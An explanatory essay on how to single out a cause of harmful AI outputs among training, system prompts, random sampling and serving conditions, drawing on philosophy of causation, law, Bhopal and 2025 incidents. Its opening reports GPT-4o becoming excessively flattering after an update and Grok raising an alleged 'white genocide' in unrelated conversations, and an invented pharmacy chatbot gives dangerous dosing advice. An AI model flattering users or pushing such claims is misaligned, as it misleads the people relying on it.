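# Choosing the cause of an AI failure among weights, prompts, sampling and deployment conditions

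## What a harmful output depends on

A harmful answer from an AI system depends on how the developer trained the model, what instructions the company running the service gave it, which words random sampling produced, and whether the surrounding software let those words through. People who investigate such failures, or sue over them, usually want to name one of these conditions as the cause. Philosophers call this causal selection, and they disagree about whether any good rule governs it. Some hold that no condition is special. Others treat some conditions as background, or pick the abnormal condition, or pick the one somebody can change. Still others divide the harm among the conditions instead of picking one.

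Companies have traced AI failures to training, standing instructions and serving infrastructure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes examples of the first two. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and the model became excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused this. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change in Grok's standing instructions. InfoQ (2025) reported that three bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure had intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and early September 2025.

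### How a model produces a reply

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for calculating with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is the text that goes in, made up of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) and the user's message. The software handles all text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

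From the weights and the prompt, the software computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\ell_{v'}}}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then samples by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. In an example from Beckers (2025), *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, "love" has a probability of 0.01, so a million draws will return it about 10,000 times. The software adds the drawn token to the text, computes new scores for the longer text, and draws again until the reply ends. Since every token becomes part of the input for the next one, an unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the reply.

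Operators can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The same question can still get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers. That order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Batch size varies with how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can alter a reply. OpenAI's developer guide, *Advanced usage*, promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who fix the seed, the number from which the random draws start. Microsoft tells its customers that it makes a best effort but gives no guarantee.

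Deployment conditions are everything around the model when it is in use, including server load, filters, tools, permissions, network access and the serving software. They determine what text reaches the model, whether anyone receives the reply, and what the reply can affect. For example, an agent with payment rights can lose money by outputting a wrong account number, while the same error in a chat window is a nuisance.

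These conditions can be grouped in more than one way. Ezell and colleagues put the system prompt in the same category as training, because both stay the same from one use to the next. Grouping by who controls each condition would often separate them, since one company may train the model and another write the system prompt. For doubtful cases, Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever category best helps an investigator find a fix.

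### The pharmacy example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on a model that it rents from a developer. One day the chatbot tells a customer to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. Three features of the setup matter:

- **W, the weights.** The developer has released a new, more obliging version of the model, and all its customers now use it.
- **P, the system prompt.** The chain has instructed the chatbot to "always answer, never refer to a pharmacist". The developer's terms permit such prompts, and 2% of deployers (the companies that build services on the model) use one.
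- **D, the deployment condition.** The chain has switched off the output filter, which reads each finished reply and blocks dangerous ones. The terms forbid this, but 10% of deployers do it.

The developer has also published a standard under which the model must send dosing questions to a professional.

Suppose someone sends the customer's request 1,000 times under each combination of conditions and counts the harmful replies that get through. Without W, the chatbot runs on the previous model version; without P, the system prompt lacks the instruction; and without D, the filter is on.

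| Conditions present | Harmful replies per 1,000 identical requests |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| W only | 2 |
| P only | 2 |
| D only | 0 |
| W and P | 20 |
| W and D | 4 |
| P and D | 4 |
| W, P and D | 60 |

The effects depend on one another. The new model alone produces 2 harmful replies and the prompt alone produces 2, but together they produce 20. Switching off the filter does nothing by itself, because the old model with an ordinary prompt produces nothing for the filter to catch. With the new model and the prompt both in place, switching off the filter triples the number of harmful replies.

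The random draw in sampling is a fourth condition, though it has no row in the table. With all three features present, 94 of every 100 replies would still have been harmless, and the customer received one of the other six.

### The but-for test, and what a random draw does to it

To decide whether a condition made a difference, lawyers and philosophers both start by asking whether the harm would have happened without it, other things being equal. If not, it is a but-for condition. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a US Supreme Court case about employment discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." He added that events often have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, the collision may depend on both.

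The test counts too many things as causes. *Causation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a president shot by an assassin. The president would not have died that way if his grandmother had never given birth to his mother, but nobody calls that birth the cause of his death. The test also misses some causes, which philosophers illustrate with two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test doesn't count her throw as a cause, although it plainly was one. The pharmacy example has no such backup, since removing any one of the three conditions lowers the rate of harm.

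Removing the prompt lowers the rate of harmful outputs, but the test is what would have happened to this customer on this occasion without the prompt. That depends on whether the random draw used in sampling stays the same or is made again.

When the reply is sampled again, each change affects only the chance that it is harmful. Removing the prompt lowers that chance from 6% to 0.4%, as does using the previous model version, and a working filter lowers it to 2%. We can't tell from a single new reply, harmful or harmless, what the original customer would have read with that change.

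If the weights or prompt change while the random draw stays the same, we can see whether the reply changes too. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison precise by separating the token scores, which come from the weights and the text so far, from the sampling noise. The method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly, and once those numbers are fixed, the weights and prompt determine the output.

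For example, suppose the next word is either "take", with a score of 2.0, or "ask", with a score of 1.0, so that "take" has a 73% chance. If the noise is 0.3 for "take" and 0.9 for "ask", the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, and the next word is "take". Without the chain's instruction, the scores would have been 1.2 and 1.8. The same noise would then have given totals of 1.5 and 2.7, and the word would have been "ask", so the instruction was a but-for condition for this draw. Had the noise been 1.5 and 0.2, "take" would have been chosen with or without the instruction.

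*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of replay to generate revised versions of student writing from two existing datasets, as a step towards feedback that shows students a better version of their own work. The researchers calculated noise that would have led a model to write the student's text, changed the prompt to ask for a different score on a marking rubric, and ran the model again with the same noise. The new text stayed fairly close to the original. But many different noise values would have produced the same essay, so the calculation gives only a plausible draw. There was no actual draw to recover, because a student wrote the essay. The researchers also chose how strongly the noise should steer the new text, which is fine for teaching but less so for finding out what would have happened.

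Beckers, a philosopher of causation, points out that probabilities alone do not determine what a different prompt would have produced on the same draw. If the draw is a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, two prompts might each lead to a harmful reply on 30 tickets. Under one possible mechanism, tickets 1 to 30 are harmful with both prompts, so changing the prompt would not have spared anyone who was harmed. Under another, tickets 1 to 30 are harmful with the first prompt and tickets 31 to 60 with the second, so changing the prompt would have spared everyone who was harmed. Counting replies cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that their choice of noise is one of several, and defend it by precedent and simplicity.

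Beckers proposes treating the draw as truly random. Every token in the reply depends on the prompt, so once the prompt is different, the old reply carries no information about the new one, and "what might have happened" is whatever the model produces on a fresh run. This approach is practical because anyone with access to the model can use it, but it gives up on a definite answer for the individual customer. Such an answer may exist, since computers calculate numbers that only look random. Recovering it would take details of the sampling software and its seed that Beckers thinks are unavailable in practice.

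This matters less when the rates are far apart, as they are in the pharmacy example. Without the prompt, at most 4 draws in 1,000 lead to harm, so at least 56 of the 60 customers who received harmful replies would have received harmless ones, however the draw works. For any one of them, the probability that the prompt was a but-for condition is between 93% and 100%, and the same holds for the new model version. The filter is simpler because it acts on the finished text and doesn't affect the draw. It would have stopped 40 of the 60 replies, and anyone who kept the dangerous reply can check whether it was among them by running it through the filter.

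Holding the draw fixed can also go wrong when a token's meaning changes between prompts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion, replaying the noise makes "2" more likely again, but option 2 is now to face the animal. The paper proposes carrying over the meaning of the action, here caution, instead of the token. Replaying the noise generally favours the original token, which biases anyone tracing a failure because it makes changes to the prompt look less important than they may have been.

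For agents, which act on the world over many steps, the surroundings add chance of their own. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, consider a user who gave an agent an instruction, saw the result and wonders what another wording would have led to. They model user, agent and environment together and produce a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with high probability. In a test on controlling a wireless network, their method did better than simply running the agent again. A set of outcomes seems about the right amount to ask for. (The rates in a real failure are another matter, since investigators must estimate them by rerunning the model.)

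### Relevance, selection and blame

Three questions about the dangerous dose are easy to confuse: which conditions were causally relevant, which of them was "the cause", and who is to blame.

A condition is causally relevant to the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The new model version, the prompt, the missing filter, the sampling draw and the customer's decision to ask a chatbot are all causally relevant.

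Calling one of these factors "the cause" goes a step beyond showing that it was relevant. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, the philosopher James Woodward uses the example of a lit match that falls among dry leaves. The match and the leaves are both relevant to the fire, but people are more likely to name the match as the cause. David Lewis, whose theory of causation rests on counterfactuals, declined to discuss such choices and called them "invidious discrimination", but Woodward thinks they follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose. On Woodward's view, whether a factor was relevant and which factor to single out are different questions about the same causal structure, and people use the answers for different purposes.

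Blame depends on people's duties, what they knew and what they could have done, so a person can cause a harmful output without being to blame, or be to blame without causing one. The harmful reply would not have occurred without the customer's question, but few would blame the customer for asking it. Another chain could switch off its filter while still using the old model and an ordinary prompt. It would break the developer's terms just as the first chain did, even though its chatbot gave no harmful replies.

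Lawmakers can choose which causal relation legal liability depends on. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to dismiss people "because of" their sex. In *Bostock*, the Court held that one but-for cause is enough, so an employer cannot avoid liability by showing that another factor also contributed. A similar rule for chatbots would stop the developer and the pharmacy chain from avoiding liability by blaming each other. Elsewhere, as Gorsuch noted, Congress has written "solely" or "primarily because of", which requires a court to compare the causes. Since 1991, an employee has also been able to win under Title VII by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", sometimes even if it was not a but-for cause of the dismissal.

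## The view that no single condition is the cause

### Mill's argument

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that when an event depends on several conditions, we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" and refuse it to the rest. His example, in the chapter *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, is a person who eats from a particular dish and dies. People would say that the dish caused the death, but eating it need not always lead to death. Death invariably follows some combination of conditions, such as the dish together with this person's constitution, state of health and perhaps even the weather. Mill used "cause" for whatever an effect invariably follows, so for him the real cause was the whole combination.

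Mill also explained why the dish looks special. Eating it was an event, while the other conditions were states that might have lasted for years. The meal completed the set of conditions, and death followed immediately. That timing makes the meal seem more closely tied to the death, but the death depended just as much on the person's constitution.

Mill thought people follow no consistent rule when they choose which condition to call the cause, not even the rule of naming the last one to arrive. It sounds right to say that a stone sank in water because of the earth, because it was close enough for the earth's pull to outweigh that of other bodies, or because it was denser than water. We even name things that did not happen, as in "the army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post." This means only that the surprise would not have happened if he had been there, not that his absence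 created the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep.

Mill concluded that we choose the cause from among the conditions in a "capricious manner", and that almost any condition can be called the cause "according to the purpose of our immediate discourse". Strictly speaking, he held, the cause is "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together". He grouped all the negative conditions under one heading, the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect.

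### What "root cause" adds to the list

In the pharmacy example, the new model, the chain's prompt and the missing filter together are not a cause in Mill's sense, because 94 replies in 100 are still harmless with all three in place. The harmful reply follows every time only if the random draw, the customer's question and the load on the server are fixed as well.

The missing filter is like Mill's absent sentinel. It produced none of the harmful text, and its absence harmed nobody when the old model was given an ordinary prompt. Naming the last event as the cause would mean blaming the random draw, and few people would accept "an unlucky draw" as the finding of an inquiry into a dangerous dose.

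Investigators call a cause the "root cause" when they stop their inquiry there and aim to fix it. Suppose one investigator names the prompt as the root cause and another names the missing filter. Both have the table of harmful replies, and they would predict the same numbers for every combination of conditions. On Mill's view, then, they agree about how the reply came about, and "root cause" adds no fact to the list of four conditions. A reader can learn from the label where each investigator stopped and what each one wants to fix.

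### Keeping causes and responsibility apart

Mill called the whole set of conditions the cause, while David Lewis, in *Causation* (1973), called each member a cause. On Lewis's theory, one event causes another if the second depends counterfactually on the first, directly or through a chain of such steps. *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (Jon Bebb and Helen Beebee, 2024) quotes a passage in which Lewis lists some of the ways people single out causes. They may pick the abnormal ones, the ones under human control, the ones they approve or disapprove of, "or just those we want to talk about". Lewis set all this aside to answer the "prior question of what it is to be one of the causes".

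Lewis was less dismissive of the whole subject than philosophers often infer from this. Brian Hanley (2021), in *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?*, points out a footnote in which Lewis said he would be open to an account of selection like the philosopher Morton White's. White's account resembles a better-known one by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, which is based on abnormal conditions. Lewis would say that the prompt was a cause of the pharmacy reply and Mill would say that it was part of the cause, but an investigator would end up with the same list of conditions either way.

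Some legal scholars want courts to keep the same distinction. Richard Wright and Ingeborg Puppe (2016), in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic*, argue that lawyers should use causal words only for causation in its basic sense, the operation of the laws of nature, and should use other words for responsibility. Legal phrases such as "proximate cause" and "substantial factor" combine the two. A court may say that a careless driver was not the proximate cause of an injury while accepting that the careless driving contributed to it. The court means that the law should not hold the driver responsible for the injury, perhaps because something highly unexpected intervened.

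The American Law Institute's Restatements, which are influential summaries of American law, mixed the two questions for 75 years, by Wright and Puppe's count. The third Restatement, published in 2010, separates "factual causation" from "scope of liability".

Wright and Puppe take their test of factual causation from Mill. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough for the effect and would not have been enough without it. This improves on the but-for test when there is more than one sufficient set. Suppose the chain's prompt had contained two instructions, either of which would have produced the dangerous reply. Removing only one would not have prevented the reply, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. Both are causes under Wright and Puppe's test, because each completes a sufficient set with the weights, the sampling draw and the missing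 filter.

A court that followed this advice in the pharmacy case would first find that the new model, the prompt and the missing filter had all contributed. It would then ask what duties the developer's terms and published standard placed on each company. Wright and Puppe describe limits on responsibility, one of which protects a defendant whose wrongdoing created a different risk from the one that caused the harm. The pharmacy chain could hardly rely on that limit, because the point of requiring a filter is to stop dangerous replies.

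### The Queen and the dead plant

If no condition is special, the list of causes becomes very long, especially when it includes things that did not happen. In an example that Bebb and Beebee discuss, Jack promises to water his neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. It would also have lived if the Queen had watered it. Most people would say that Jack's failure caused the plant's death and the Queen's did not, though the death depends on both in the same way. Similarly, the customer would not have been harmed if any pharmacist in the country had phoned with the right dose. Mill puts negative conditions under a single heading, which covers both the missing filter and the missing phone call.

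Bebb and Beebee use "egalitarianism" for the view that our ordinary concept of causation treats all such conditions equally, and they ask whether it is true. If people mean what they say about the Queen, and are right, it is false. Whether something counts as a cause would then depend partly on who promised what. In the pharmacy example, rewriting the developer's terms could change what caused the reply without changing anything that happened on the server.

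An egalitarian can answer that the mental process behind these judgements is faulty, for instance because a wish to blame Jack inflates our sense of what he did. But it is hard to show that the process is faulty without assuming that egalitarianism is true. Bebb and Beebee describe two pairs of philosophers who agree that we compare what happened mainly with what normally happens, and so overlook the alternatives to normal events. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe regard this as competent use of the concept of causation, while Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer regard it as a bias.

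Another answer is that people avoid saying things that are true but misleading. If a driver asks where to buy petrol and you mention a station that you know has closed, you say something true but imply that the station is open. Saying that the Queen's failure to water the plant killed it would likewise suggest that watering it was her job. On this account, we all know that her failure was a cause, in the limited sense that the plant would have lived if she had watered it, but we see no reason to mention it.

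Bebb and Beebee call the existing experiments on causal judgement "far from conclusive" on this question, which seems right. One reason is that many of them ask participants about one candidate at a time, or ask for "the" cause, so a low rating could mean either "not a cause" or "not the one worth mentioning". In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, two people had to be logged on for a computer to delete some emails, and one of them was breaking a rule. When participants could answer that the deletion happened because both had logged on, over 90% chose that answer. But when Randolph Clarke and colleagues told some participants that a collision had many causes, this did not make them more likely to count a driver who had broken no rule as a cause.

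Investigators can list the conditions that contributed to a failure without settling whether ordinary speakers use "cause" selectively. Bebb and Beebee note that, whatever the ordinary word means, a court may need to establish what harm a defendant's negligence caused before it asks about culpability. The question matters more when investigators publish, because if ordinary speakers do use "cause" selectively, many readers of "the cause was the system prompt" will conclude that the model had nothing to do with the dangerous dose.

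### Choosing for a purpose

In a footnote, Mill came close to stating a rule for which condition we call the cause. A reviewer had objected that when someone dies of poison, nobody says the cause was that the person had a body, although a body is a necessary condition. Mill agreed, and replied that the condition we name is always one that the hearer might need to be told about. Everybody knows that people have bodies, so we don't normally mention it. But if Faust and the devil Mephistopheles drank the same poison and only Faust died, we might well say that he died because he was human and had a body.

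Another of Mill's examples is a chairman whose casting vote decides a law. The chairman's vote did no more than any other vote in favour, but we call it the cause when we want to insist on the chairman's personal responsibility. In both of these cases, Mill showed that the choice of cause varies and what it depends on. Someone who knew the speaker's purpose and what the hearer already knew could often predict the choice, which we would not expect if it were capricious.

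Woodward's more general reply is that people who select a cause are answering a particular question, such as which factor it would be best to act on, and that the answer can be objectively right or wrong once the question is fixed. He considers several goals people might have in selecting a cause and finds that none fits all the experimental results. He also finds cases where people choose badly given the goal they seem to have.

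In one of Woodward's cases, a badly malnourished person may die of any of many infections. The doctor filling in the death certificate will probably write down the infection that happened to come along. Public health researchers are likely to name malnutrition, since without this infection another might well have killed the patient. Woodward sides with the researchers and uses the case to criticise the usual practice.

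The random draw in the pharmacy example resembles the infection. A different draw would probably have spared this customer, but as long as the new model and prompt stay in place and the filter is missing, customers who ask the same thing will keep getting harmful replies at the same rate. The draw is therefore a poor choice of cause for anyone who wants to protect the next customer, and rejecting it is not arbitrary.

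Lewis and many philosophers after him worried that selection depends on human concerns and so has no place in an account of what causes what. Woodward replies that selection is only one of many kinds of causal judgement. Whether a poison is likely to kill anyone who swallows it, for example, doesn't depend on how many people swallow it. If half of all deployers used a prompt like the chain's, instead of 2%, people might be less inclined to call the prompt the cause, but it would raise this chatbot's rate of harmful replies just as much, so the table would stay the same.

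### The dispute over Bhopal

Hanley tested Mill's pessimism on a real dispute. In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released tons of toxic methyl isocyanate into the air, killing thousands of people and permanently injuring hundreds of thousands more. During routine cleaning, a worker had failed to insert a device that would have kept water out of the chemical tanks if a valve failed. A valve leaked, and water ran into a tank and reacted with the chemical, causing the release. Investigators concentrated on the worker's error.

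Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies safety, looked at the condition of the plant instead. To save money, its operators had disabled safety devices, including early warning alarms and the refrigeration of the tanks. The equipment for neutralising escaped gas could handle only much smaller releases, and the water curtains did not reach as high as the point where the gas came out. Alarms sounded so often in normal operation that workers could not tell when one was real. The managers had ignored safety audits.

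Everyone in this dispute accepts that both the error and the state of the plant were causes. Mill would say that the real cause was all the conditions together and end the argument there. Hanley thinks the argument looks like a clash of tastes only because neither side has stated its purpose. Leveson's purpose is to prevent disasters, which gives a basis for comparing the two causes. The same mistake at another time, or elsewhere in the plant, would probably have done little harm, whereas the bad state of the plant could have turned many different mistakes into a disaster. Woodward calls a causal relation more stable if it holds under a wider range of circumstances. Hanley argues that the more stable cause is more useful to know about for predicting and preventing disasters.

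He adds that conditions like these also change how dangerous other causes are. In the pharmacy example, the harm the missing filter adds depends on whether the new model and the prompt are also present.

Hanley doesn't claim that the state of the system is always the right choice. Investigators who are still piecing together what happened need the chain of events closest to the accident, and in simpler systems those events may also be the best place to prevent the next one. He also considers the objection that the most stable cause was the existence of the plant, since there could have been no disaster without it. He answers that safety engineers' job is to make plants safer without closing them. Someone with a wider remit could seriously propose closing them. Similarly, the pharmacy chain could stop using a chatbot, and whether that counts as a fix depends on what the chain has asked its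 investigators to consider.

The comparison at Bhopal rests on engineering judgement, because nobody can rerun the disaster with a careful worker and the alarms still off. Investigators can rerun a chatbot, and the pharmacy table lists the rate of harm after each change. Changing the prompt lowers the rate to 4 per 1,000, while restoring the missing filter lowers it to 20, so an investigator would be wrong to call the missing filter the root cause on the grounds that restoring it would lower the rate more than any other single change. The term "root cause" adds no fact until the investigator states its purpose, after which the claim can be checked against the table.

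Mill was therefore right that the choice of cause depends on the purpose, as both Woodward and Hanley accept, but he was wrong to infer that the choice has no principled basis.

Hanley also worries about who benefits from Mill's conclusion. The plant's corporate owners have largely avoided or denied responsibility, and "bad actors", he writes, would gladly agree that nobody has a right to single out an important cause. The risk is real, but it is a mistake to infer that nobody is responsible because no condition is "the" cause. Mill's view still counts every contributor as part of the cause. He would object to a developer who says "the cause was the chain's prompt", because that singles out one condition.

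Selecting one condition as the cause can be just as convenient for a company. Hanley points out that a rule that picks the abnormal human act would single out a poorly trained worker at Bhopal and pass over the people who had let the plant decay. He suggests that if liability should fall on whoever is best able to prevent disasters, it should fall mainly on the companies that controlled the state of the plant. No account of what caused the gas leak can establish that liability should be assigned this way. Wright and Puppe would want a court to argue for that openly, as a claim about justice.

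## The view that some conditions are only background

### INUS conditions

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie accepted that every effect depends on many conditions and asked what people mean when they name one of them as the cause. His example is a house fire that experts attribute to an electrical short circuit. The experts know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. They also know that it was not sufficient, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right spot. According to Mackie, they mean that the short circuit, the material and the missing sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and that the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit.

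He called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set. In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of an effect $H$ if

$$H \text{ occurs exactly when } (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y,$$

and neither $A$ nor $X$ is enough alone. Here $X$ is the rest of the set that $A$ belongs to, and $Y$ stands for all the other ways the effect could come about. Someone who says that $A$ caused $H$ on a particular occasion usually implies that $A$ is at least a condition of this kind, that $A$ and $X$ were both present, and that no sufficient set without $A$ was present. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute one of these points.

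In the pharmacy example, let $H$ be the dangerous reply and $A$ the chain's prompt. $X$ contains all the other conditions that, together with the prompt, fixed what the customer read. This full set, prompt included, was not necessary for $H$, because on other draws the new version gives a dangerous reply even with an ordinary prompt and the filter on. For at least 56 of every 60 customers harmed, the prompt was a necessary part of the set, and so an INUS condition of the harm.

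The missing filter counts as a cause less often. A working filter would have let 20 of the 60 dangerous replies through, so its absence made no difference to those 20 customers and, on Mackie's analysis, did not cause their harm. The chain still broke the developer's terms in the same way for all 60.

An investigator can make a causal claim without filling in $X$ and $Y$. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is. This suits AI failures because nobody could list everything a reply depends on, down to how a particular chip rounds numbers. If removing the prompt cuts the failure rate from 60 to 4 per 1,000, the investigator has good evidence that the prompt belongs to some set of conditions sufficient for the failure.

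Wright and Puppe's test for courts rests on nearly the same idea, but it gives a different result when two sufficient sets of conditions are complete at once. In one of Mackie's examples, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into the same spot. Each is redundant given the other, so neither meets Mackie's conditions. He thinks this agrees with ordinary speech, because people hesitate to say that either caused the fire. He leaves us free to add a rule that both did, and Wright and Puppe have adopted such a rule.

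None of this singles out one condition, because every non-redundant member of the set is an INUS condition, including the customer's question and the random draw. According to Mackie, we pass over most of them because we take them as given.

### The causal field

Mackie borrowed the idea of a causal field from the philosopher John Anderson. The field is the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. If "What causes influenza?" means why some human beings catch it and others do not, the field is human beings in general. The question may also mean why some people exposed to the virus fall ill and others do not, and then the field is people exposed to the virus. The cause has to separate the cases in the field where the effect occurs from those where it does not, so nothing present throughout the field can be the cause.

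His other example is a man with skin cancer who was exposed to radiation. If we ask why he developed cancer now and not earlier, the field is his own life, and the radiation may be the answer. If we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the radiation is part of the description of the field. The cause must then be something else, perhaps in his constitution.

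Fields also limit how many conditions a sufficient set must include. Strictly speaking, the short circuit and the inflammable material were not enough for the house fire, since a nuclear explosion might have destroyed the earth a moment later. Mackie replies that such an explosion falls outside the field in which we are considering the fire. Likewise, a power cut at the data centre would have protected the pharmacy customer, but people asking about the dangerous dose are not comparing it with a day when the servers were down.

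A feature can be part of the field or a possible cause, but not both in answer to the same question. When we say that something happened to a house because of one of its features, we imply that it would still have been the same house without that feature. So anyone who says that the chatbot gave the dangerous reply because of its new model version implies that it would have been the same chatbot on the old version. A customer of the pharmacy would probably agree, but an engineer testing the new version might not, because the version is what she is investigating.

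### The pharmacy example in three fields

Suppose the chain wrote its prompt and switched off its filter long before the developer released the new version. Which condition we call the cause then depends on which cases we compare.

| Field | Constant throughout | Harmful replies per 1,000 | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deployers of the new version | New version | 2 for a deployer with an ordinary prompt and the filter on, 60 for this chain | Prompt and missing filter |
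| This chain's chatbot before and after the update | Prompt, missing filter | 4 before, 60 after | New version |
| Identical requests to this chatbot after the update | New version, prompt, missing filter | 60 | Random draw |

A developer who asks why one deployer has much more trouble than the others is asking about the first field. The new version can't be the answer, because every deployer in the comparison uses it. The prompt and the missing filter can both be answers, and the field doesn't rank them.

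If the chain asks why dangerous replies have suddenly become common, it is comparing its chatbot with the same chatbot a month ago. The new version can explain the rise, but the prompt and the missing filter can't, because they were there all along.

The customer may ask why the failure happened to them and not to others who sent the same request to the same chatbot. Only the random sampling can explain that difference, so "bad luck" is a correct answer.

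These answers don't contradict one another. In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), Mackie held that a causal statement answers a causal question, which may be unspoken. Broadbent's *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (2007) quotes a passage in which Mackie expands "What caused this explosion?" into a question about what made the difference between this case and other cases, within a certain range, in which there was no explosion. People who name different causes may have different ranges in mind.

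### When a setting can be taken as given

Engineers can often sensibly treat deployment settings as given. If complaints jump on the day of an update, an engineer has good reason to ignore a prompt that has not changed for years, because something that stayed the same cannot explain the increase.

"The new version caused it" is a true answer to "What changed?", but it is a mistake to use it to answer "What should the chain have done differently?" To answer that, we have to treat the filter as something that could have been different, since somebody at the chain decided to switch it off.

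If we compare a system only with its own past, we stop noticing a bad decision once it has lasted long enough. Something like this happened in the dispute over Bhopal. If we compare the plant on the night of the disaster with the same plant a week earlier, we are likely to treat the disabled safety devices as background and focus on the worker's error. The disabled devices stand out when we compare the plant with well-run plants handling the same chemical. Comparing only the deployers of the new version similarly favours the developer, because it takes for granted the developer's decision to release a more obliging model.

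An investigator can make a finding hard to misread by stating the field in it, as in "With the prompt and filter settings that the chain already had, the new version raised the rate from 4 to 60 per 1,000." The investigator can also ask, for each setting held constant, whether anyone chose it and could have chosen otherwise. If so, at least one comparison should let it vary. Mackie's theory does not require this. He thought it "in general an arbitrary matter" whether we count a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, and that may be right as a point about what words mean. But investigators shouldn't treat the choice as arbitrary when people will use their findings to assign blame or plan repairs.

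### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

People who compare the answers of AI models usually take the serving software as given and assume that the same weights and prompt will give answers of the same quality. That assumption failed in August and early September 2025, when serving faults affected Anthropic's Claude models. Developers complained publicly that Claude had got worse, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some speculated that the company was throttling its service or had quietly changed its models. In Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, McAllister (2025) explained the faults and denied that the company ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

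The longest-running fault began on August 5, when routing software started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much more text at once. About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much worse, and InfoQ put the share at 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud platform, at most 0.18% of requests were misrouted, and on Google's, less than 0.0004%. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

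On August 25 a faulty setting on some servers began to corrupt the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. Tokens that should almost never appear occasionally received high probabilities, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and obvious errors appeared in code. The problem lasted until August 28 for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault was in how the software chose the next token. Before sampling, the software discards the least probable tokens. To do this quickly on Google's chips, it used an approximate method of finding the most probable ones (an approximate "top-k" operation). For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. McAllister wrote that the same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next. The fault also came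 and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The engineers took weeks to work this out. Their regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not look at the bad answers. The three faults also overlapped, with different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change in traffic. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems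 that serve customers.

Claude's serving software, not its weights, changed between July and late August. Some users who compared Claude across those months suspected a secret change of model, because the weights seemed the obvious thing that could have changed. They had mistakenly treated the serving software as background.

The routing fault also shows that the cause can change with the field within a single incident. The difference between July and mid-August was the fault introduced on August 5. That fault was present on both August 28 and August 31, so the difference between those dates was the new way of spreading traffic. Both findings are true, and an engineer needs both, because reversing only the traffic change would have left 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers.

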